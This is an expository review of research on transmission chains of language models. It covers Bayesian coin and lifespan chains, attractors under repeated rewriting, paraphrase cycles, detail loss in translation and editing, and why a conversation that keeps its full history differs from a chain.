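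It would help to give a model the same count many times and measure the spread of its answers. After 7 heads in 10 flips, a model that repeats the proportion gives 70 every time, while the answers of those Bayesian samplers would typically vary by about 14 in either direction.

Cui and Yu also ran the lifespan task. The maximum-likelihood answer is the man's current age, because a shorter life is impossible and a longer one makes it less likely that you would meet him at exactly that age. If a model answered this way, its chain would shrink toward age 1. None of the six models did this, and each one's predictions settled into a similar distribution from every starting point. The lifespan results therefore support the method better than the coin results do, though they still don't show that the models were sampling from a posterior.

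I'd be more wary of applying the method to questions without known answers.

Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 when AI might surpass human capabilities in all areas if it reached human level by a given year. They drew the year for each new prompt at random between 2024 and the previous answer, and the median answer settled at 2042. Suppose instead that a model has no view about the date and always adds ten years to the year in the prompt. Once its answers settle at an average of $A$, the years drawn will average halfway between 2024 and $A$. Adding ten years to that midpoint must give $A$ again, so $A$ is 2044. This chain would also pass the starting-point test, but its result would reflect the ten-year gap and the experimenters' choice of 2024.

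### Chains that settle on a single rule

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, predicted that chains of language models end at a peak of the prior instead of reproducing the whole distribution. In their theory, each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis given $m$ examples from the previous learner, and an optional filter removes hypotheses that fail at some task. Their first proposition is that, after enough generations, the learners all hold the same hypothesis, a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass the filter.

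They prove this by treating the chain as a form of expectation–maximization, a statistical method that improves an estimate in alternating steps. If we replace the $m$ examples with the average over everything the previous hypothesis $h_{t-1}$ could produce, the next learner chooses

$$h_t = \arg\max_h \left[\frac{1}{m}\log P_0(h) + \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p(d \mid h_{t-1})} \log p(d \mid h)\right]$$

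where $P_0$ is the prior. The last term is largest for $h_{t-1}$ itself, because no other hypothesis fits its data better on average. So the learner switches from $h$ to another hypothesis $h'$ only if

$$\frac{1}{m}\log\frac{P_0(h')}{P_0(h)} > D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid h')\big)$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data the two hypotheses produce, which is never negative. Every switch therefore leads to a hypothesis with a higher prior probability. The chain stops when no hypothesis that produces similar enough data has a higher prior, so it may not reach the hypothesis with the highest prior overall. More examples make switching harder, and if the hypotheses are clearly distinct, enough examples stop it altogether.

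Real learners see particular examples, which sometimes favor a less probable hypothesis by chance, so the maximizing learners in the "Gavagai!" example sometimes spoke the less favored language. The proposition is best read as describing where a chain tends to go when chance has little effect.

A second proposition is meant to connect this theory to language models. According to this proposition, a model given examples by a copy of itself in effect picks the most probable hypothesis and continues from it, because the weight of every competing hypothesis falls exponentially as examples are added. This assumes that the model weighs hypotheses in a Bayesian way. It also requires many examples, and the prior has the least influence when there are many.

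The experiments are more persuasive than this argument. Ren and colleagues gave models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku examples of objects that did or didn't turn on a light. The model stated a rule that labeled each object "on", "off" or "undetermined", then used the rule to generate new examples for the next call. With five objects, there are 243 possible rules. Over successive calls, probability concentrated on very few of them, and did so faster at lower temperatures.

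The experimenters also changed the prior on purpose. In one prompt where the examples fitted any label for the fifth object, GPT-3.5 gave "off" a probability of only about 6%. They renamed the object "screen" and added the sentence "Turn off the screen after the experiment." This made "off" more likely without adding any evidence about the light. They tried six strengths of this hint. When only one object turned on the light in the starting rule, five of the six chains converged on "off", generally faster with stronger hints. When four objects turned it on, the examples counteracted the hint more.

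Because the experimenters manipulated the prior, this result is better evidence of its influence than a resemblance between end points. It also shows that the prior in these chains depends on the prompt. Every call contained the same hint, so the chains moved toward the model's prior given that hint, which may differ from how it behaves without one.

For the filtering step, a program checked each proposed rule against the eight starting examples and reported any failures to the model. In a version without the program, the model checked its own rule. With the newer of two GPT-3.5 versions, the final rules fitted an average of 5.6 of the eight examples with no check, 6.6 with self-checking and 7.4 with the program. The share of these rules that labeled the screen "off" was 80%, 95% and 100%, respectively. So filtering can preserve information from the starting examples while the chain still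 moves toward the prior on whatever those examples leave open. Other models were less consistent. Self-checking lowered the share of "off" from 90% to 60% for Claude 3 Haiku, and Mixtral's share was 20% with no check.

The same tendency appeared when nobody stated a rule. Models extended a list of acronyms, 20 at a time, and increasingly chose ones that spell common words. The starting list still affected the result: the share of common words reached 94% by the end when 4 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, but 44% when only 2 were. Passing on only uncommon acronyms kept the share between 22% and 50%.

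The weights stay fixed in all these chains, whereas retraining a model on its own output can change its prior as well as its data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reports on ten generations of retraining with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each generation started again from the original model, so only the data changed. One measure was how consistently Llama's sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. It rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of passages that scored best on language tasks held it at 0.48, but keeping a random 70% didn't help. According to the paper, Ren and colleagues' theory of steady amplification doesn't predict this rise and fall. The fixed-weight chains are the closer comparison for drift within a conversation.

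### Whether models update like Bayesian learners

Both the lifespan chains and Ren and colleagues' theory assume that models learn from their prompts in a roughly Bayesian way. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this. Suppose a Bayesian learner has seen 50 flips of a coin and makes up more flips from its own predictions. The invented flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change what it predicts:

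$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$th flip, $n$ is the number of real flips and $k$ is any positive whole number. Falck and colleagues had models continue sequences of 50 flips. Over 25 invented flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, although GPT-4 didn't for two of the three coins. Over 100, departures were more common. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the rule even over short continuations. They concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

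Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, which tested models' predictions after real flips. All the open models they tested began biased toward heads, then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that they gave recent flips more weight. Example flips also influenced the models more than a statement of the coin's bias did. This is compatible with the less favorable result, since a model can handle each real flip reasonably well and still make errors over a long sequence of flips it generates itself. In a transmission chain, the model makes only one inference per call, so the short-run results matter more.

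But even small errors in one inference can matter when a chain repeats them. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models 100 coin flips, one per turn. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often went too far toward 0 or 100%. A model that exaggerates like this in a coin chain will push the chain to the extremes even faster than one that repeats the proportion, again without expecting biased coins.

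A model may not have a single prior for a chain to reveal. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) built chains in which a model repeatedly replaces one variable given the others. They point out that such a chain has a unique stationary distribution if every value always has some chance of appearing, even when the model's answers don't fit any single joint distribution. In that case, the chain settles into a compromise between inconsistent answers. Convergence from every starting point therefore shows that the chain has a stable long-run distribution, but not that a prior produced the model's answers.

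For lifespans, one could check whether a single prior explains the answers across ages. Under Zhu and Griffiths's likelihood, the posterior probability of a lifespan $h$ is proportional to $p(h)/h$ for every $h$ above the man's current age. The ratio of answers of 80 to answers of 90 should therefore be the same for a 20-year-old as for a 60-year-old. If it isn't, no prior combined with that likelihood can explain the answers, even if the chain converges.

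### Chains on 2026 models

In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) ran a related procedure with pictures on more recent models, namely GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The pictures came from an image generator with ten sliders, each controlling one visible feature. At each step, the model saw the current picture and a version with one slider moved, and chose the one that better matched a description such as a trustworthy face. The chosen picture became the current one. Cherep and colleagues ran ten chains of 2,000 choices for each of 23 descriptions.

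If $\pi(z)$ measures how well picture $z$ matches the description in the model's judgment, the chain samples pictures in proportion to $\pi$ as long as the model chooses the new picture $z'$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z)+\pi(z')}$$

Like the coin and lifespan chains, this method needs choices that are random in the right proportions, and a nonzero temperature doesn't guarantee that.

Cherep and colleagues found both familiar biases and unexpected ones that direct questions hadn't revealed. Their results suggest that chains can still uncover biases in current models, but the study didn't repeat the coin or lifespan tests. It also measured what a model associates with a description in its prompt, which is narrower than how the model behaves without instructions.

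## What repeated rewriting does to a text

The coin and lifespan chains passed on one number at a time. A model that rewrites a whole text can change its tone, length and facts at once, and the next call receives only the rewritten text. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) followed such chains for 50 rewrites.

One starting text was a furious online comment to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer was still ending the friendship over those remarks, but in much calmer language. The chain ended with a sermon on empathy and authentic relationships when the model was told to take inspiration from each text, and with a eulogy for a dear friend when it was told to continue each text.

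Perez and colleagues chose 20 starting texts (five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments) to vary widely in toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. Positivity ran from −1 to 1 and reflected the emotional tone of the words. Difficulty was roughly the years of schooling a reader would need, based on sentence length and the share of long words. Length was the number of characters. Each of six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, ran five chains from every text under each of the three instructions.

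Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. Positivity kept most of its original spread when models rephrased, but changed visibly under the other two instructions. Texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B. The first rewrite predicted these changes poorly. When models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one rewrite, but after nine, Llama 3 8B's were much less toxic.

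### How a regression line locates an attractor

An attractor is a state that a repeated process approaches from many different starting points. To find one, Perez and colleagues took the 100 chains for each model and task and fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0$$

Here $y_0$ is the score of the original text, $y_{50}$ is the score after 50 rewrites, $I$ is the intercept and $s$ is the slope.

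Suppose that for positivity $I = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$. The line predicts that a gloomy text with a score of −0.8 will end at −0.02. If another 50 rewrites have the same effect, it will reach 0.29, and 50 more will take it to 0.42. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 will go to 0.66, then 0.56, then 0.53. Both are approaching the score that the line leaves unchanged, which is

$$y^* = \frac{I}{1-s} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

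Each set of 50 rewrites multiplies the distance from $y^*$ by $s$, so after $k$ sets

$$y_{50k} = y^* + s^k\,(y_0 - y^*)$$

Perez and colleagues call $y^*$ the attractor's position and $1-s$ its strength. In this example, the strength is 0.6. A strength of 0 means that texts don't converge, and a strength of 1 means that the initial score doesn't affect the expected final score.

If a pull with a strength of 0.6 acts evenly, each rewrite closes less than 2% of the remaining distance. That would be very hard to notice in a single rewrite.

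The coin flippers' average bias follows the same kind of equation, so a chain of Bayesian learners would have an attractor in this sense. But so would any other process with a slope between −1 and 1, and every combination of model, task and measure met that condition. The line also describes only averages. With both Llama models, the positivity scores gathered around two separate values, and a straight line may place the attractor between them, where there are few texts. Scores that scattered widely, regardless of the starting text, would give a slope near 0 and so a strength near 1.

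The method also assumes that rewriting affects a model's own prose in the same way as it affects the human writing the chain started from. Perez and colleagues tested this in part by fitting the line to the first 10 steps and comparing its predictions with the texts' scores after 50 steps. The scores had moved toward the predicted positions, which suggests that the method predicts at least the direction of change fairly well.

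### Why freer tasks pull harder

Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Averaged over models and measures, the difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was probably between 0.22 and 0.42.

The obvious explanation is that an instruction to keep the meaning keeps the new text close to the old one. An instruction to continue a text constrains the model much less, particularly since the model outputs only the new part. The original comment about Vietnam was gone after one step, and by the third call the model was continuing a continuation.

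These tasks differ in other ways too, so Perez and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on a single task. They always asked for a new text inspired by the old one, but varied the permitted changes from "very minor" to "radical". The more freedom the model had, the stronger the attractors became for toxicity, positivity and difficulty. Length was an exception, perhaps because "minor changes" suggests changes to content. Raising the temperature also strengthened the attractors when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued one, a task that already gave it plenty of freedom.

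In Bayesian terms, a model rephrasing a text is like a learner who has seen 90 coin flips, compared with 10 for a model continuing one. The less of the earlier text a step preserves, the more the model has to fill in from its prior.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Scores can converge while the sentences keep changing. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, tracked exact sentences under greedy decoding, which amounts to temperature 0. Starting from "We begin with a prologue," Qwen2.5 7B repeatedly changed "begin" to "start" and back. Llama 3.1 8B settled into alternating between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one.

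Under greedy decoding, each sentence always leads to the same next sentence. Because there are only finitely many sentences of a given maximum length, the chain must eventually return to an earlier sentence and repeat the same loop from then on. These loops are surprisingly short and begin surprisingly early. Often the chain reaches a fixed point, a sentence that the model returns unchanged.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same alternation in eight models over 15 rounds of paraphrasing. They scored how closely each paraphrase matched the one from two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning an exact match. The average score was 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. Switching between prompts or models at random did not eliminate the cycles. But the procedure encouraged repetition, because at each round they generated ten candidates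 and used the most probable one as the next input. Choosing a candidate at random instead weakened the cycles.

The task explains much of the two-step pattern. A paraphrase is supposed to differ from the text it paraphrases, so the model has to change the sentence at each step. But the earlier sentence is also a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so the model can return to it. Wang and colleagues tested this by also showing the model the version before the current one and requiring the new version to differ from both, and the chains then moved in cycles of three.

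Random sampling delays repetition. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rephrase each of 450 sentences 500 times in a row at temperature 0.7. The average chain produced 24 to 31 different sentences in the first 50 steps and 104 to 163 over all 500, depending on the source. About two thirds of the chains from film scripts and book summaries, and three quarters of those from news, were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps.

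Such a chain settles into one stationary distribution, whatever sentence it starts from, only under certain conditions. The coin flippers met those conditions, but Geng and colleagues point out that the conditions may not hold here.

If rewording a sentence about a prologue can never produce one about a traffic accident, or the reverse, chains that start from these sentences will end in different places, just as the "Gavagai!" chains without mistakes do.

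A chain may also cycle regularly. Qwen's alternation has a stationary distribution, with a probability of one half for each sentence. But a chain that starts at "begin" is always at "begin" after an even number of steps, so its probabilities never approach one half. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a stationary distribution can't grow as a chain runs, but here it stays at $\log 2$ and never shrinks.

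Sampling can break a strict cycle, but it may still leave some sentences unreachable from others. Geng and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some rewordings impossible. Without that cutoff, any sentence could follow any other, which would guarantee a single stationary distribution. Reaching it could still take far more rewrites than anyone would ever run.

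They also estimated how often each common sentence would appear if the 500-step chains continued indefinitely. They measured how often each one led to every other in the first half of each chain, and calculated the stationary distribution these frequencies imply. This distribution predicted the second half less well than the first half's sentence frequencies did, so even 500 rephrasings of one sentence were not enough for the chains to settle.

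### Facts lost in translation and editing

A chain can also move steadily away from its starting text in no particular direction. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten round trips through Thai with Llama 3.1 8B, the story was about a bus fined \$50,000 because of a falling rock. After 100, it was about a small car that had received \$50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion.

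Bartlett's readers replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones. Some of these changes fit that pattern, such as slabs becoming rocks, which are more common in stories. But a car receiving compensation is an unfamiliar idea. This looks more like an accumulation of translation errors, which later calls couldn't correct because none of them saw the original. On news stories, Llama lost facts more than four times as fast in translation through Thai as through French. Lower temperatures and stricter prompts reduced the damage.

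Leaving things out has a similar one-way effect. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a short news article about library renovations and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On average, 8.8 of 26 details survived 100 steps. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the number then leveled off. Names and places tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and supporting figures tended to disappear. In other chains, texts that started out very certain or very doubtful converged on moderate confidence.

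The instruction explains some of the loss, because it asked the model to keep only the important parts. The model largely decided what was important, so its selection may reflect trained habits. But the loss could level off without any pull toward a prior. A model that rewrites the text without inventing details can't restore a vote count that an earlier step left out, so the list can only shrink until it contains nothing the model would drop. At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to present the information to a human reader, and almost none of the lost detail came back.

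Rare details can disappear even when nothing selects against them. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves this for simple models that learn word frequencies from their own output. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words and the model writes 10,000, the word has a 37% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, a model that learns only from that output can never produce it again. Chat models in a rewriting chain don't relearn their vocabulary, but each one also sees only the previous version of the text.

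Editing gives the strictest test of information loss because an experimenter can choose edits that should cancel out. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested such edits on documents from 52 professional fields. In one task, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by category, and a fresh session merged them again. Each session saw only the current files, so the edits formed a true chain. A model that made no errors would return the original document every time.

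After 20 edits, the documents had lost about a quarter of their content on average, even with three of the strongest models of early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4, the score fell below 60% after 100 edits. The losses slowed but never stopped. About 80% of the damage came from occasional failures that each cost at least ten percentage points, with little change in between. A steady pull toward a prior would more likely cause small changes at every step. But the score measures only how far a document has moved from the original, so the errors could share a direction it doesn't show.

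Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. This may depend on how precisely the instructions specified the result. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier work in which models had the looser task of repeatedly refactoring code, and their programs converged on particular patterns.

### Whether the end point is a prior

Perez and colleagues found that the level of positivity the texts moved toward depended on the instruction. It was nearly 0.3 higher for taking inspiration or continuing than for rephrasing, although the uncertainty was large, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.5 for each difference. This is evidence against rephrasing being just a slower route to the model's prior. If it were, every instruction should lead to the same level, as in the coin chains, where more data slowed the approach to 0.5 but didn't change the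 endpoint. For difficulty and length, the estimates were too uncertain to tell the tasks apart.

Each instruction could be seen as giving the model a different prior, as the hint about turning off the screen did in Ren and colleagues' chains. If so, the end point, like theirs, need not match the model's default behavior.

Rephrasing chains also keep their subject. The angry comment became milder, but it was still about Vietnam and the end of a friendship. A chain that sampled from a prior over texts would eventually change the subject to something unrelated, such as football or tax law. So at most, some properties of the text approach values that the model tends to produce, while the instruction to rephrase preserves the rest. The paraphrase cycles don't fit the sampling theory either, because a chain that alternates between two sentences forever never converges to a distribution.

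Perez and colleagues don't assume that language models have priors in the way people do. They define an attractor only as the fixed point of a repeated process. I think that is the right reading of their regression, which measures where texts go but not what the model expected. Bartlett had no separate measure of expectations for his owl and cat either. Passing the starting-point test wouldn't show that the texts moved toward what the model expected. To check that, one could ask each model to write about the same subjects from scratch and see whether the chains end near those texts.

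There is better evidence that training shapes the end points. Perez and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Post-training moved the attractor toward shorter and more difficult texts, but hardly changed it for toxicity or positivity. So these chains reflect something the models learned, but for properties like toxicity and positivity, a pull toward pretraining text would look the same as a pull toward the post-trained default.

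*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models don't pull text toward ordinary human writing, at least in a single revision. The study had models revise essays that people had written in 2021, then mapped the essays by meaning. People's own revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them much further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. A pull toward typical human writing should have moved the essays closer to other human essays. The map has only two dimensions and covers one collection of essays, so it can't settle whether such a pull exists.

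Wang and colleagues offer another reason to think that chains approach something general. As their chains went on, each paraphrase became easier to predict from the one before, even for a model that had written neither. They suggest that different models tend toward the same statistically favored wording. But if later paraphrases change only a few words, each would become easier to predict because it mostly repeats the one before, whether or not its wording is typical.

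A chain can also amplify an accident. In one of Perez and colleagues' chains, Mistral 7B was continuing a text about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players. One continuation included 12 hashtags, and the next had 283. By the 45th step, the text was almost nothing but hashtags and short slogans about inclusive design. Mistral presumably wouldn't write an article about chess that way from scratch, but once the hashtags appeared, each call was continuing a text that already contained them.

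## Why a conversation with its full history is not a chain

In a rewriting chain, later calls can't restore what an earlier call left out, whereas a chat model rereads the whole conversation before each reply. The coin flippers show how much difference this makes.

The learners again start with the prior Beta(5,5), which is equivalent to ten imaginary flips, five of them heads. Each table row begins with ten flips, nine of them heads, and gives the average bias that learners expect after each step. These numbers illustrate the theory and don't describe any language model.

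| What each learner sees | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: the previous learner's 10 flips | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.5 |
| Full history: the first 10 flips and all of the learner's own predictions since | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.7 |
| Chain with an anchor: the previous 10 flips and an instruction worth 10 flips | 0.767 | 0.722 | 0.707 | 0.7 |
| Chain with outside data: the previous 10 flips and 10 new flips of the real coin | 0.767 | 0.722 | 0.707 | 0.7 |

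The average returns to the prior only in the plain chain, the case that Griffiths and Kalish analyzed.

### A learner who rereads everything

A learner that has seen nine heads in ten flips expects heads with probability 14/20, or 0.7. Suppose the same learner makes every later prediction too. It predicts the next flip by drawing heads with probability 0.7, adds the result to the record, rereads the whole record as if every flip were real, and predicts again.

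If the first prediction is heads, the learner's expectation rises to 15/21, about 0.714. If it is tails, the expectation falls to 14/21, about 0.667. Heads is more likely, and the two changes cancel out:

$$0.7 \times \frac{15}{21} + 0.3 \times \frac{14}{21} = 0.7$$

The same thing happens at every later step, and with any prior. Let $D$ be the record so far, $h$ a hypothesis and $z$ the learner's next prediction, which it draws with probability $p(z \mid D)$. Once $z$ is on the record, the hypothesis has probability $p(h \mid D, z)$. Averaging over all the predictions the learner could have made gives

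$$\sum_z p(z \mid D)\, p(h \mid D, z) = \sum_z p(h, z \mid D) = p(h \mid D)$$

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second sums over the possible values of $z$. So rereading its own predictions doesn't, on average, change the probability the learner assigns to any hypothesis. This probability is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value.

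The learner with the full record applies its prior only once, whereas a chain applies it again at every step.

Individual runs still move, because the record works like an urn with 14 red balls and 6 blue ones, where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same color. An early streak of blue makes later blue draws more likely. Each added ball changes the mixture less than the one before, so the mixture settles, but at a different value in each run. For the coin, these values follow the distribution Beta(14,6), with a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 3% of runs settle below 0.5. One conversation can therefore drift quite far and stay there even if the model has no tendency in that direction, so it takes many conversations to detect an average pull.

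The learner's average estimate also stays at 0.7 no matter how much weight it gives its own predictions. A learner that knows it made them up should ignore them, and its estimate will stay at exactly 0.7. If it instead counts each prediction as ten real flips, its estimate will swing more widely, but the average will still be 0.7 because it predicts heads with the same probability it currently assigns to heads.

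We can apply this to a persona by replacing the coin's bias with how the Assistant behaves, as in the formula from *The Persona Selection Model*. The model's earlier replies are then evidence about that behavior. If the model initially assigns a fairly high probability to this Assistant talking like a vampire, conditioning on its own replies shouldn't, on average, lower that probability.

### A chain that keeps its instruction

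Some systems are between a chain and a full history. An agent might begin each step with its original orders and the latest version of a file, and nothing else. In the anchored row of the table, the prior, the instruction and the last output each count as ten flips, and the instruction asks for 90% heads. If $b_t$ is the share of heads at step $t$, then on average

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{5 + 9 + 10\,b_t}{30}$$

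Starting from 0.9, each step removes two thirds of the remaining distance to 0.7. For a prior with mean $\mu$ and weight $w_p$, and an instruction that asks for $\alpha$ and has weight $w_a$, the plateau is

$$b^* = \frac{w_p\,\mu + w_a\,\alpha}{w_p + w_a}$$

The weight of the last output affects how quickly the chain reaches the plateau, but not how high the plateau is. Doubling the instruction's weight to 20 flips raises the plateau to 23/30, or 0.767. A standing instruction therefore prevents a complete return to the prior, but it would have to outweigh the prior completely to produce full compliance.

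This could explain behavior that declines and then levels off, but the example declines only because someone else supplied a first output with 90% heads, as an experimenter might by scripting an opening in perfect character. A learner who sees only the instruction expects (5+9)/20, which is also 0.7. If it writes the first output itself, it starts at that level and stays there.

A model can drift away from its own first reply in this way only if the instruction counts for less in later replies. If the instruction counts as 40 flips at the first reply and 10 after that, behavior starts at 0.82 and falls to 0.7. An experimenter can't tell from the shape of the curve whether this has happened, and so also needs to know who wrote the opening turns.

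### New data from outside

In a conversation, the user also adds something new at every turn. Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, studied chains with a similar supply of outside data, both mathematically and in experiments with people, to learn when knowledge accumulates over generations, as it has in science. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) reports that accumulation depended on what learners passed on.

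When learners received examples from their predecessor mixed with examples from the world, and couldn't tell them apart, learners at the end of the chain did no better than a learner who had only the examples from the world. The last row of the table shows why. The chain settles at 0.7, which is what a single learner expects after seeing ten real flips. New flips keep the chain away from its prior, but the chain doesn't build on the old flips.

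Knowledge did accumulate when each learner passed on its full posterior and the next learner used that as its prior. This is equivalent to passing on all the outside data that anyone in the chain has seen. With ten new flips per learner, the expected bias after $t$ learners is

$$\frac{5+9t}{10+10t}$$

The estimate is 0.7 after one learner, 0.8 after three and 0.86 after nine, approaching the true value of 0.9. The prior still counts as ten flips, but its influence shrinks as the record grows.

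Whalen and colleagues tested an intermediate case. They arranged 927 people into 45 chains and asked them to work out which of eight blocks were "blickets". Each person saw two, four or six of the blocks tested on a machine that usually lit up for blickets, and also saw how the previous person had sorted all eight. In most conditions, accuracy improved over the first few generations and then leveled off. The previous person's sorting contained their conclusions but not how sure they were, so the next person couldn't tell a well-supported answer from a guess. An agent that replaces its history with a summary may have the same problem.

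A chat model with its full history in context resembles a learner who inherits all the outside data. This helps accuracy but can weaken an instruction's effect. Suppose the instruction counts as ten flips with nine heads, and each user message counts as one flip of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After 40 messages, an ideal learner puts the probability of heads at 0.37. This is because the user has supplied four times as much evidence as the instruction did, not because the learner has forgotten anything or the prior is pulling it back.

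If the learner also adds one prediction of its own after each message and treats it as evidence, its expectation is 0.42 instead. Its earlier predictions slow the change because they reflect what it expected at the time, so carryover slightly helps preserve the instruction's effect in this example.

In the version without those predictions, the average falls past 0.5 after about 13 messages and keeps falling. An experiment stopped at that point would appear to show a perfect return to the prior. If the user's messages instead resembled flips of a fair coin, the average would move to 0.5 and stay there. Ordinary requests to an assistant might work like this, because they tend to come before ordinary assistant replies in the training data. To find out whether the user or the prior is responsible, an experimenter has to change what the user writes and see whether the end point changes too.

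### What a return to the prior requires

An ideal reader of the whole history is not pulled toward its prior on average. A model that reverts to its prior must therefore violate one of the proof's assumptions or be responding to the user.

The simplest possibility is that early information is lost. Suppose our learner can read only the latest ten flips, so each new prediction pushes the oldest flip out of view. By the eleventh prediction, none of the real flips are left and the average has fallen to 0.57. By the twentieth it is 0.53, and it continues toward 0.5 because the process has become a chain again.

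The information can also lose influence while remaining visible. A learner who gives older flips less and less weight will also drift to 0.5, but more gradually. Gupta and colleagues found this kind of tendency in language models.

But fading evidence brings back the prior only if the prior doesn't fade too. If the ten imaginary flips lose weight at the same rate as the real ones, the average across runs stays at 0.7, while individual runs drift to almost all heads or almost all tails. Riis proves a similar result for rare words, whose expected frequency stays the same from one generation of text to the next even though chance tends to eliminate them. In a chat model, the trained habits are in the weights, which are the same at round 100 as at round 1, while the instruction gets further away from the text the model is writing. So the instruction could plausibly lose influence while the habits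 don't, but the coin example doesn't show whether this happens.

The proof also assumes that the learner predicts heads exactly as often as it expects heads. Suppose instead that each prediction leans toward a fair coin by one tenth of the distance to 0.5, so that the learner produces 68% heads when it expects 70%. It later treats those predictions as evidence for a fairer coin, and the average falls to 0.67 after 80 predictions. The learner slowly returns to the prior even though it loses none of the history and underweights none of it. Post-training could have this effect if it made a model's replies slightly closer to the default than its interpretation of the conversation implies.

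A learner who always predicts the more likely side instead grows more confident in that side. Starting from a 0.7 expectation of heads, it predicts heads every time, and its expectation rises to 0.8 after 10 predictions and 0.9 after 40. Temperature 0 could strengthen an established persona in the same way. In a chain, by contrast, choosing the most probable hypothesis strengthens the pull of the prior. The analogy is loose, though, because choosing the most likely next word isn't the same as choosing the most likely behavior.

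Finally, the learner has to believe that the coin stays the same. If it thinks there is a 1% chance before each flip that someone swaps the coin for a fair one, its average prediction will fall to 0.57 after 100 flips. It expected this fall from the beginning, so its beliefs are consistent. A language model may have learned from its training text that people tire of staying in character, and would then drop a persona after a while. One could test this by asking the model at the start of a conversation how the character will be talking at round 100. If the drift comes from such an expectation, the model's forecast should include it.

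### Whether real models keep a steady average

Falck and colleagues motivated their test of the martingale property with a medical trial. A drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to invent the other 50, to help the company decide whether to stop the trial early. If inventing them changes the forecast on average, the model has produced knowledge without any new data. They call this an "introspective hallucination".

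They compared the average of the first invented flips with the average of later ones. They also checked whether an invented flip is as closely related to flips much further on as it is to the very next one, as it should be for a learner that weighs the whole record equally. A learner that favors recent flips would fail this second check even if its overall average never moved, so the second check is more useful for detecting underweighted history.

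Falck and colleagues suggest that models may fail more often on long runs of coin flips because they occasionally stop treating the sequence as coin flips. If this has a 1% chance of happening at each flip, it will happen at least once in about 63% of runs of 100 flips. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to make a mistake, and a mistake doesn't necessarily move its behavior toward the prior.

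In another version, written in words, the model read descriptions of 80 patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease, then generated 40 more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from what a Bayesian learner would do. On the coin task, the largest GPT-3 model did better than either, possibly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been post-trained to follow instructions and GPT-3 hadn't.

None of this shows that the models were returning to a prior. The experiment gave them enough real data to make the prior almost irrelevant. When Falck and colleagues replaced their ideal learner's flat prior with one that strongly favors tails, the range of acceptable results on one of the coin checks changed by only about 0.0001. Their checks can detect a drift but weren't designed to identify what the models drift toward.

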